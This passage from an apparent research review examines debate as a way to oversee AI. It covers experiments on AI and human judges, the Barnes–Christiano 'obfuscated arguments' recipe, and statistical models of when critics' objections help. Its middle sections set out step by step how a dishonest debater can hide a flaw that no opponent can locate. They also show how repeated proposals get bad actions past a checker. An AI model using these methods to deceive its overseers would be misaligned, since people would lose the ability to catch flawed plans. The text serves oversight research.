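The judges in the last two rows also checked less when a critic was present. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised the two sides' claims. In one debate, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right answer is 1. The critic named this input but misstated what the program prints. The judge drew up a table that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and accepted the program with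 99% confidence.

Telling a judge to do its own checks can cause false rejections instead. Qwen3.5-35B, instructed to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test, rejected one correct program that the critic had also approved. It cited an error that would occur when an index equals −1, but the preceding line of the program rules out that case. Removing these instructions improved the judge's verdicts in consultancy and cut the gain from debate by half, to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate for this pair.

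In the three combinations where debate helped, the verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed in 94% to 99% of cases, because the judges already had the information they needed from the critic's opening statement. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance. False rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of all verdicts and false acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%, so the rebuttals made the judge more lenient but no more accurate.

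*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account of the same project, adds competition mathematics. Debate now beats consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. In one of the two new successes, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.75 on mathematics in debate and 0.68 in consultancy, but it also scored 0.75 when it read only the solution. The critic only offset the harm done by the proposer's unopposed arguments.

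A commenter on that account, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that a critic free to agree is just part of "a scaffolded grader", and that safety research needs to test real opponents. The researchers agreed that their debates were not adversarial. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favours debate because judges score higher on it when they divide their verdicts more evenly. The researchers replied that debate had also raised plain accuracy, by 7.6 to 10.9 points in the three original successes, so the choice of measure does not explain the result.

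They also found that the judges were wrong much more often when the critic was wrong, which is hard to reconcile with their own explanation. The recall of the Qwen3.5-35B judge fell from 0.88 to 0.47. The researchers concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, although the transcript review had found that this judge did its own checking in nearly all of its correct verdicts. Problems that the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge as well, which would explain part of the drop. But the review's checking rates cover only correct verdicts, and a judge may well appear to check a solution while it follows the critic. If so, the judge repeats the critic's errors, which in these experiments were mostly approvals of wrong solutions.

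### Other judges and reviewers

Small models used as judges tend to err towards acceptance, even when they are shown the correct answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution. The three best judges accepted a wrong solution in 60% to 65% of their errors.

That figure is a share of the errors, and the judge's error rates on wrong and correct solutions may differ much more than it suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of solutions are correct and the judge errs in 10% of cases, with 62% of the errors being false acceptances. The judge would then accept 31% of the wrong solutions but reject less than 5% of the correct ones.

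Letting a judge reason for longer sometimes made it more deferential. On one set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B judged 96% of solutions correctly when it had to answer at once, but 86% when it could reason at length. The additional errors were mostly on solutions with partly sound reasoning and a wrong final answer. The judge followed the plausible steps and lost track of the answer it had been given. Instructions could also make some judges too lenient or too strict. Asking LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient cut its accuracy by 10 points because it accepted wrong answers, and asking Phi-4-mini to be strict cut its accuracy by 12 points because it doubted correct ones. The best judges barely reacted to either instruction.

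Some untrained reviewers reject too many correct solutions. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad problems, and it got 52 right. Different models then reviewed the solutions, accepting or rejecting each one. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 41 of the 48 wrong ones but also 18 of the 52 correct ones. gpt-oss-20b, a reviewer from another model family, rejected 27 wrong solutions and one correct one. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, rejected two wrong solutions and no correct ones.

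Gemini's mistaken reviews did little damage because it usually kept its original answers. It changed only three of the 18 correct answers it had wrongly rejected, and all three became wrong. Final accuracy with self-review was 58%. If Gemini had also replaced the other 15 with wrong answers, accuracy would have been 43%, lower than with no review. With gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, accuracy was 64%.

Tanveer calls the study a pilot. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have led them to complain about missing steps. Also, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which makes it look somewhat more lenient than it was. Even so, the results show that a critic that wasn't trained to win votes isn't necessarily lenient. The weakest reviewer accepted nearly everything, but a capable one found fault with a third of its own correct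 work.

The longest arguments in this group of studies are research proofs. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another criticises it over many rounds. The critic normally remembers earlier rounds, but the system replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds, and a fresh copy must also approve the final proof. In FirstProof, a challenge with ten unpublished research problems, expert referees judged six of the system's proofs correct or in need of only minor revisions.

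The critic made one clear error in each direction. It approved one proof that relied on a technical claim the cited papers did not support. It rejected another at every stage, although the referees later judged the result correct up to minor revisions. When the team investigated the false acceptance, GPT-5.5-Pro partly recognised the weak point but did not see how much depended on it, and judged that it needed only minor revision. It called for major revisions after seeing a human solution, and accepted that the central claim was unproved after reading the referees' reports.

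On a third problem, a critic that remembered earlier rounds approved versions of an incomplete proof seven times, while a fresh critic rejected it every time. Repeated checks may therefore catch more errors if each critic starts without the earlier exchanges. A fresh start does not help if the author and critic misread the problem in the same way. In separate tests on problems from working mathematicians, two of the 21 reviewed results correctly solved easier problems than the mathematicians had asked about. Schmitt and colleagues expect their critic to miss such cases because it shares the author's reading of the problem. A planner and its critic could likewise agree on a sound plan for the wrong goal.

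### Human judges and AI judges

All of these judges were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared AI judges with human ones. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judge chose a statement before and after the debate. The human experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

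Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This improvement was statistically significant, but the group had started below the 50% expected from guessing. Among people who questioned a single AI defending one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. People who were confident after reading a debate were right more often. In a pool that included people who later discussed the debate with others, 74% of answers given with at least 75% confidence were correct, compared with 61% of all answers.

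The results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic, to imitate the people's starting points, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 7 and 10 points, while Sonnet 4 did not improve. Debate helped some AI judges, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

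Adding more AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When seven copies of Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one. In panels of different models, the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges had less to gain from the debate because they already knew many of the facts. Without an instructed belief, most of the larger models started at around 85% accuracy or above, and they were still far more accurate than the people after the debate. The instructed judges faced a different conflict, because the researchers told them to answer from an assigned viewpoint but to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. The larger judges were also close to the debaters in ability, whereas the people were not experts in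 any of the topics.

This makes it risky to apply results from AI judges to human overseers, because they could understate or overstate how much debate would help. If debate helps mainly by supplying what the judge does not know, experiments with well-informed AI judges underestimate its value to people. Google DeepMind's judge, for example, could solve most of its problems unaided. But the successful judges in Elasky's experiments could trace a program or compare a grid cell by cell. A person who lacks the time or skill to do this might believe the critic without checking, as the weaker AI judges did. The human experiment does not settle the question, because its judges chose between two short factual claims. It did not measure whether people are too ready to accept a proposal or too ready to reject one, and Carro and colleagues warn that their task required no reasoning over many steps.

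The difference also matters for the original plan to have a model that predicts human verdicts judge most of the debates. Such a model could agree with people about the proposals themselves but respond differently than people do to the arguments. To find out, developers would have to compare how the model and people change their verdicts after reading the same debates.

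## How a flaw can be hidden where neither side can find it

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano was testing debate with human participants when it ran into obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate.

### Debates about physics

In these tests, people who understood a physics question stood in for the AIs. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (*Writeup*, 2020) took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, whose problems need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team later screened its judges with a short test, in which they had to get all five critical reasoning questions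 right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Its first debates let both sides write freely, and they didn't work reliably even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the debate away from the weak parts of the argument.

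The team therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. The opponent concedes or contests each objection, and the next round covers one contested objection. Whoever wins the last round, which should concern one narrow claim, wins the whole debate.

This made evasion harder but left room for ambiguity. In a debate about a melting iceberg, "the iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air bubble or the ice alone. The dishonest debater used one meaning to argue that the iceberg's displacement increased and the other to argue that the water spilled over. The team's remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy does not know what was said later, so a dishonest debater has to settle on one meaning in advance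 or risk a contradiction that the other side can show to the judge. When the debaters are people, a teammate who has read only as far as the disputed claim can replace the copy.

A dishonest debater could also stall by returning to the same question whenever it was its turn to choose the topic, so that the debate never reached anything the judge could check. To prevent this, the team made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If neither side wants to do so, the debate ends.

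None of these rules helped when the honest debater didn't know where the mistake was. In one test, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But there was also an argument that one pipe would squirt further. By Bernoulli's principle, a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure, and higher pressure makes water squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. Under the team's rules, the judge assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

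Barnes and colleagues wanted every debate to be decided by one small claim. They did not want to rely on the judge to weigh the point about perpetual motion against the argument from Bernoulli's principle, because a judge who has to compare two large arguments in an unfamiliar field will often get it wrong.

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often create such arguments deliberately. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. They published several examples but no figures on how often judges fell for them. Barnes told a commenter that they had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Their experiments show that skilled people can hide a flaw from themselves and from an equally skilled opponent, but they don't show how often this would decide a debate.

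### The recipe

The proposer starts with an answer it must defend, whether or not the answer is true. It looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough that assuming it supports the answer, and it should sound like something an honest debater would say. The proposer then asserts that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

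If the answer is wrong, the critic knows that at least one of these two assertions is false but cannot tell which, because the subclaim is as likely to be true as not. Whichever assertion the critic attacks, the proposer defends it in the same way, with a new subclaim. After many repetitions, the proposer either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily defend the false answer.

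Suppose a proposer plans to move a city's emergency call centre to a new building overnight without losing a call, and offers the subclaim that the backup phone lines can carry the full load for six hours. This is probably true if the plan is sound, but if the plan is unsound, the lines may or may not be the reason. A critic may have a good general reason to distrust the plan, for instance that similar moves have nearly always gone wrong, but can't tell from this whether the lines will fail or the move will fail even though the lines work.

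Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how evenly the recipe can spread suspicion. In logic, "*A* ⇒ *F*" means "if *A*, then *F*", and it is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. The proposer wants to establish a false statement *F*. It picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. To defend *A*, it picks another such statement, *B*, and makes two claims:

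- (1.1) *B* ⇒ *A*
- (1.2) (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*

To defend *A* ⇒ *F*, it picks a statement *C* and does the same:

- (2.1) *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- (2.2) (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

If *A* is true, claims 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, because *A* is the conclusion of each. But *A* ⇒ *F* is then false, so either 2.1 or 2.2 must be false. If *C* is true, 2.1 is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion. If *C* is false, 2.1 is true because its premise is false, and 2.2 is the false claim. If *A* is false, *A* ⇒ *F* is true, so both claims about *C* are true. By the same reasoning, one of the claims about *B* is then false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true.

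| *A* | *B* or *C* | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| true | *C* true | 2.1 |
| true | *C* false | 2.2 |
| false | *B* true | 1.1 |
| false | *B* false | 1.2 |

Exactly one of the four claims is false. If *A*, *B* and *C* are independent and each is as likely to be true as false, each claim has a one-in-four chance of being the false one.

Each further round doubles the number of claims. After ten rounds, the full argument has 1,024 claims, one of them false. The proposer doesn't have to write them all down, because it needs only one new statement per round. A critic that guesses at every turn reaches the false claim in one debate out of 1,024. In all the others, the last claim is true, the judge confirms it, and the proposer wins.

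The recipe works only if the critic is as uncertain about *A*, *B* and *C* as the proposer intends. A critic who knows whether *A* is true knows which half of the argument to attack. Barnes later doubted the recipe for this kind of reason, and in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) found it plausible that the recipe fails for many propositions, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. For example, an engineer's beliefs about phone lines, staffing and software are connected, so a false assumption about one may soon contradict something the engineer knows about another.

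Errors can also become harder to find as a debate narrows. In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues imagined in 2018, the critic always knows which half of the range has the wrong count. Barnes and colleagues consider a similar problem in which the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges and have to estimate over longer ones. Suppose both happen to know the total for one long range, and the proposer overstates it by 8. The proposer estimates the count in each half, adds about 4 to each estimate so that they sum to the false total, and presents both as exact. The critic can only estimate these counts too, so it has to guess which half to pursue. Each split roughly halves the overstatement, to about 4, then 2, then 1, and after that most of the counts on the path are correct. If the debaters need twenty splits to reach a range they can count, there are about a million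 such ranges, and only about eight of them have wrong counts. The critic's chance of reaching one of those is roughly 1 in 130,000.

### The factoring example

The best-known illustration of the problem involves factoring RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. An honest debater can therefore prove that RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors by running such a test and proving that the test is reliable.

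Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it isn't. A number that isn't prime always has a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* in that range and asserts that there is no factor below *X* and none from *X* to the square root. It chooses *X* so that both assertions look equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that one of them is false but not which one. If it could tell every time a range was split, it could find the factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, gives a version in which the dishonest debater splits the whole range into many intervals at once, and the honest debater can only check every one.

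The dishonest debater can also turn the complaint around. It can assert that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere, without knowing where.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular example to cause trouble in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about a primality test are much easier to find than factors. Failing to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there is none, whereas failing to find a factor would be hardly any evidence that none exists. Overseers could also forbid arguments that consist of searching a huge range. In the 2025 discussion, Barnes attributed the difference to debaters' mathematical concepts, which let them quickly judge whether a lemma in the honest proof is correct, so they would know where to look if something were wrong.

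Barnes and Christiano considered the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones. They also pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### Why honest arguments look the same to the judge

An overseer could avoid accepting bad proposals by refusing to trust any argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes agreed with this in 2025, and added that the problem had always been how to tell obfuscated arguments from a certain class of honest ones. An overseer who rejects both kinds also turns down many sound proposals.

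An honest argument for a difficult conclusion can also be long and fail if any one of its many steps is wrong, so length and complexity do not distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones. The honest argument may also differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the conclusion. An expert relies on shortcuts and instinct, but when arguing before a layperson has to justify each shortcut or do without it. This makes the argument longer and less familiar, even to the expert.

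To compare two honest arguments, Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of each. The first already had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written. Where it reached claims a judge could assess, the largest disagreement was between a probability of about 100% from the honest side and 96% from the dishonest side. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. The second had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a claim a judge could assess. They expected the honest side to lose if the debate happened to focus on one particular claim, and to need a different way of explaining the forces on the iceberg.

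The demand for 99% confidence comes from how the rules score probabilities. Declaring the more accurate debater the winner would reward exaggeration. If a claim is 98% likely, a debater who puts it at 99.99% would beat an honest opponent 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a logarithmic rule, which severely penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose the honest debater gives a step 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%. If the step is right, the honest debater gains ln(0.999/0.96), or about 0.04 points, relative to the opponent. If it is wrong, the honest debater loses ln(0.04/0.001), or about 3.7 points. The honest debater has the higher expected score only if the judge considers the step at least 98.9% likely.

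Small doubts compound in an argument that needs every step to hold. If the argument has 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 29%. A dishonest critic can therefore make a sound argument look more likely wrong than right by expressing slight doubt about every step, without naming a flaw.

Spot checks do not help the judge much, because every step in the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step in the obfuscated one. In the example with 1,024 claims, a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

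### Possible answers

One response is to hold a separate debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. An honest debater wins such a debate only by convincing the judge that the opponent could point to a flaw if there were one. A commenter suggested this kind of debate to Barnes, who agreed it was the obvious next step but worried that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that a certain approach makes things needlessly messy. That feeling can be reliable, but the physicist cannot break it down into steps that a layperson can check.

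The critic could also test whether the proposer can do what it claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how this would work in the factoring example. The critic multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the product. If the copy again declares every interval free of factors, the critic reveals the primes to show that the proposer's assurances can't be trusted. The test works only if the critic can create a similar problem whose answer it knows, and the proposer can't tell it from a real one.

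These conditions do not always hold. In some cryptographic puzzles, the solver searches for an input that makes a scrambling function produce a particular output, and creating even one solved example is as hard as the search. A reader of the post pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know". One author replied that this would count against the proposer only if the two problems were similarly difficult, and that they knew of no useful way to define similar difficulty. In the call centre example, the critic would have to invent another city's relocation that contained a hidden flaw the critic knew about and that the proposer could not recognise as a test.

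A simpler solution is to make the proposer write out the whole argument before the debate begins. The critic reads all of it and points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The theory behind the 2024 post guarantees that the honest side can win here without much more computation than solving the problem takes, and that the judge's work does not grow with the length of the argument. Barnes thought real debates would probably look much like this.

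But it works only if the debaters can write and read the whole argument, and the 2018 proposal was meant for much longer arguments. An AI may have learned a shortcut for answering a question from its training data, while an argument made of steps that humans can check could be about as long as the training data itself.

Barnes and Christiano describe the loss in terms of complexity theory. With cross-examination, debate can in theory settle every problem in NEXP, a class believed to be much larger than PSPACE, the class in the 2018 result. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. When debaters' computing power is limited, overseers can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, which covers problems whose answers have a proof short enough for an ordinary computer to check using some random numbers. Cross-examination does not make up for this loss because it exposes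 only what the opponent knows or has committed to, and a proposer who does not know where the flaw is cannot reveal it.

A long argument can still be trustworthy if it is robust, meaning that it fails only when many of its parts are wrong. If such an argument did fail, a random search would soon find a flaw. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is either short enough or robust enough. It seemed to them that experts are right to be 90% confident in many more situations than those where they could write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. Experienced people are often right to be that confident in their plans.

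### Flaws that survive selection

A flaw can be hard to find even if nobody tried to hide it. If a planner generates many plans and submits one that passes a check, the check rejects plans with flaws it can detect, so any bad plan that passes has flaws the check cannot detect.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that when a system keeps proposing actions until a checker allows one, the checker's error rate on a single proposal is a poor guide to whether the action that finally goes ahead is safe. If the checker passes 5% of bad actions and its errors are independent, a system that proposes only bad actions has a 64% chance of getting one through within twenty tries, even if it knows nothing about the checker's weaknesses.

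OpenAI saw the effect of selection in an experiment with human reviewers. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), it trained a version of GPT-4 to critique computer programs. This critic found many more deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors paid to review code. Another experiment, in the paper's appendix, used difficult problems from programming contests. The model of the time rarely solved these, so the researchers generated many programs for each problem until they had one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors saw both programs, each with one AI-written critique, and had twenty minutes to decide which was correct without running the code.

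The critiques made no significant difference. The critics could not find the bugs in the failing programs, and the contractors' own accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the contest was unequal, because they had used far more computation to find the programs than to criticise them. They tested an early critic, took one critique per program, and did not study whether more effort by the critic would have helped. The result is weak evidence about a critic with equal resources, and much weaker evidence about the models of 2026.

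It also differs from the problem Barnes and Christiano described. Their honest debater knew the argument was wrong, whereas OpenAI's critics may not have known which program was faulty. The tests exposed the bad programs at once, but an overseer usually has no such test for a plan and learns about the flaw only when someone carries the plan out.

Selection also explains why an accepted solution to a hard problem deserves less trust than an accepted solution to an easy one. Let *c* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *e* the chance that the checker passes a wrong one. If the checker passes every correct attempt, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is

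(1 − *c*)*e* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*e*).

With *e* = 5%, about 5% of accepted solutions are wrong if half of all attempts are correct. If only one attempt in twenty is correct, 49% of accepted solutions are wrong, even though the checker is the same.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted one of its solutions, and then asked human experts to review accepted solutions. The experts found 28% of them wrong where the model had needed two attempts, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges also reviewed accepted solutions, and in the hardest group one judged 24% wrong and the other 13%. If the experts were right, each AI judge missed at least half of the wrong solutions in that group. AI critics with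 the same blind spots would not have warned an overseer about them.

Adding more judges does not reliably help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), eight AI judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of those answers were each accepted by at least six judges, so a majority vote would have accepted them too.

Requiring unanimity can work much better. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that searches for proofs of olympiad problems and stops only when two differently trained versions of a model have each judged a proof eight times and approved it every time. About 1% of the incorrect proofs in a test set passed. When the developers required only 14 of the 16 approvals, 17% passed, and they accepted one more incorrect proof for every additional correct one. Much of the protection came from the difference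 between the two versions. One version alone accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the other rejected six of those. A third, more lenient version would have rejected only two.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that, unlike the 2024 critics, can search a project's entire code and run programs. It found a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. But when the researchers gave it less computation, its performance fell faster on code written by AI than on code written by people. They also had to test it on bugs that people had already identified, so the results don't measure how well it detects flaws that nobody has found.

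### Whether the problem arises in practice

Researchers still treat deliberately obfuscated arguments as an open problem for debate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says the critic can do no better than guess at random, and that finding a solution is an area of active research. According to UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw, since each side loses if it cannot identify a flaw in the other's case. If the judge must accept or reject a single proposal, a draw is not possible, and the rule for unresolved debates determines which error the judge makes.

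There is little direct evidence on how often the problem occurs. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, said in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect it. Irving hoped for more studies with human participants and for datasets designed to elicit such arguments. Barnes favoured experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high standard for success, such as reaching the right answer almost every time. An experiment that only tests for a significant improvement over a baseline needs many cheap, shallow debates, which are unlikely to contain a long obfuscated argument.

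Barnes also saw reasons why the problem might be rare. The recipe may not work for most claims, and there may usually be a short, robust argument for anything the debaters know. The honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Christiano had offered a possible counterexample, an AI that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. It may know what a sentence means only because of many small patterns in the text, and so have no short argument for its translation.

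In the discussion of the 2024 post, a co-author suggested that a milder form of the problem is common and can arise whenever the task is to find the best option. A proposer presents the best plan it has found so far, and may know that further work would turn up a better one. In most such cases a critic with more computing time can find the better plan, so overseers could check whether the verdict changes when they give one side more resources. Factoring is different because there are no partial answers to find before the complete one.

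All of this assumes that the proposer does not know where the flaw is either. A commenter asked Irving what happens when the proposer knows and the critic doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two are equally capable, which is reasonable if they are copies of one model and the critic can see the proposer's reasoning or the information it used. A proposer that is stronger than its critic, or very different from it, could make arguments that the critic cannot counter.

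*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can, with little computation, produce an argument that an honest opponent of similar ability can refute only by solving an intractable problem. Its protocol and the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) both change the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to solve such a problem.

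## What an objection, or the lack of one, tells the judge of a long plan

A judge who cannot check a plan still has reason to trust it less if the critic objects and more if the critic does not. For long plans, however, both reasons can become very weak.

### Objections

In a made-up model, each sound step of a plan has a 5% chance of drawing an objection that the judge finds plausible. A bad plan has exactly one bad step, and the critic spots it half the time. The steps are independent, the judge initially thinks the plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and nobody checks the objections.

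A good plan with *n* steps escapes objection only if all *n* steps do, so it draws at least one objection with probability

1 − 0.95^*n*.

A bad plan has *n* − 1 sound steps and a bad one, so for it the probability is

1 − 0.5 × 0.95^(*n* − 1).

| Steps | Good plans that draw an objection | Bad plans that draw an objection | Chance that a plan is bad, given an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 59% | 72% |
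| 20 | 64% | 81% | 56% |
| 50 | 92% | 96% | 51% |

An objection to a five-step plan is a real warning, but with fifty steps it raises the judge's probability that the plan is flawed only from 50% to 51%, because nearly every plan that long draws one. The critic in this model is honest and leaves 95% of the sound steps alone, but a fifty-step plan gives it fifty chances to be wrong. Objections from the trained critics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which in the end rarely conceded that a solution was right, would be even less informative.

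### Silence

If the critic has examined every step and raises no objection, the judge learns the same amount whatever the plan's length. A bad plan escapes objection 53% as often as a good one (0.5/0.95), which lowers the chance that the plan is bad from 50% to 34%. But this seldom happens with long plans. The critic raises no objection to 77% of good plans with five steps, but to only 8% of good plans with fifty.

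Often nobody can examine every step that closely. Suppose the judge picks five of the fifty steps at random and checks them without error. If the plan has one bad step, the judge will find it 10% of the time. A good plan always passes this check and a bad one passes 90% of the time, so a clean check lowers the chance that the plan is bad only from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. To get that chance below 10%, the judge would have to check 45 of the fifty steps.

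A critic can help by suggesting where the judge should look. If the critic picked the five steps to check, and those steps included the flaw in half of flawed plans, finding no error in them would lower the chance that the plan is flawed to 33%. One version of the DeepMind team's instructions told a critic that found no error to suggest where to look, but not to call the solution correct, since it might have missed a mistake.

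### If the assumptions are wrong

How much an objection reveals depends on how the critic's false objections are spread over the plans. Suppose the critic misunderstands one plan in five and objects to a quarter of its sound steps, but never objects to a sound step in any other plan. On average, it still objects to 5% of sound steps. Yet only 20% of good fifty-step plans draw an objection, compared with 60% of bad ones, and an objection raises the chance that the plan is bad to 75%. If a critic instead objects to something in every plan, its objections carry no information, however short the plan is.

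Flaws can also be connected. A planner who gets a budget wrong may repeat the mistake in ten of the fifty steps. Five random checks would then find it 69% of the time, and finding no mistake would lower the chance that the plan is bad to 24%. The same arithmetic explains why Barnes and Christiano were willing to trust a long argument if it could fail only by having many flaws. In an obfuscated argument, by contrast, the critic has no idea which step is bad, so it objects to the bad step no more often than to a sound one, and the judge learns nothing from the objection.

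The judge's starting odds should also depend on the plan's length. If each step independently has a 2% chance of being bad, 90% of five-step plans are good, but only 36% of fifty-step plans are. An objection lowers that 36% to 35%, while silence from a critic who has examined every step raises it to 59%. In this example, the judge learns far more from the plan's length than from the objection.

The judge gains most by checking the objections, and a fifty-step plan draws only about three on average. If the judge assesses nine out of ten objections correctly, at least one objection survives the check for 22% of good plans and 57% of bad ones. A surviving objection raises the chance that the plan is bad to 72%, as much as an unchecked objection does for a five-step plan. This fits with *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which found that critics helped only when judges treated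 their objections as claims to verify.

Checking works less well if the critic senses that something is wrong but describes it incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 382 solutions to graduate-level science questions, half of which contained a flaw written by an expert. The strongest model they tried, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, correctly identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. Some misses reflect ambiguity about which error comes first, since o3 matched the experts only 79% of the time even when it could compare the flawed solution with a correct one. The models did much worse with arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong in 40% of cases, and human experts in 26%.

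If the critic misdescribes a real flaw, a judge who checks the objection may find nothing wrong at that point in the plan and accept it. In the invented model, 43% of bad fifty-step plans get past a judge who checks the objections. If the critic misdescribes one real flaw in three, and the judge dismisses those objections, the figure rises to 55%.

### The burden of proof

An overseer who wants fewer errors of one kind can shift the burden of proof. In OpenAI's physics debates the critic bore it, and in policy debate the side that proposes a change bears it. In the model, the overseer can shift it gradually by choosing how many unchecked objections a fifty-step plan must draw before the judge rejects it.

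| Objections needed for rejection | Good plans rejected | Bad plans accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 4% |
| 2 | 72% | 19% |
| 3 | 46% | 42% |
| 4 | 24% | 66% |
| 5 | 10% | 84% |

For fifty-step plans, each additional objection that the judge tolerates means rejecting fewer good plans but accepting more bad ones. The percentage of good plans rejected and the percentage of bad plans accepted add up to between 88 and 96. They would add up to 100 if the judge ignored the critic and rejected plans at random, so none of these rules is much better than chance. For five-step plans, a judge who rejects at the first objection rejects 23% of the good ones and accepts 41% of the bad ones, a total of 64. Checking the objections to fifty-step plans brings their total down to about the same level. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, because shifting the burden of proof only changes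 how the judge responds to the evidence.

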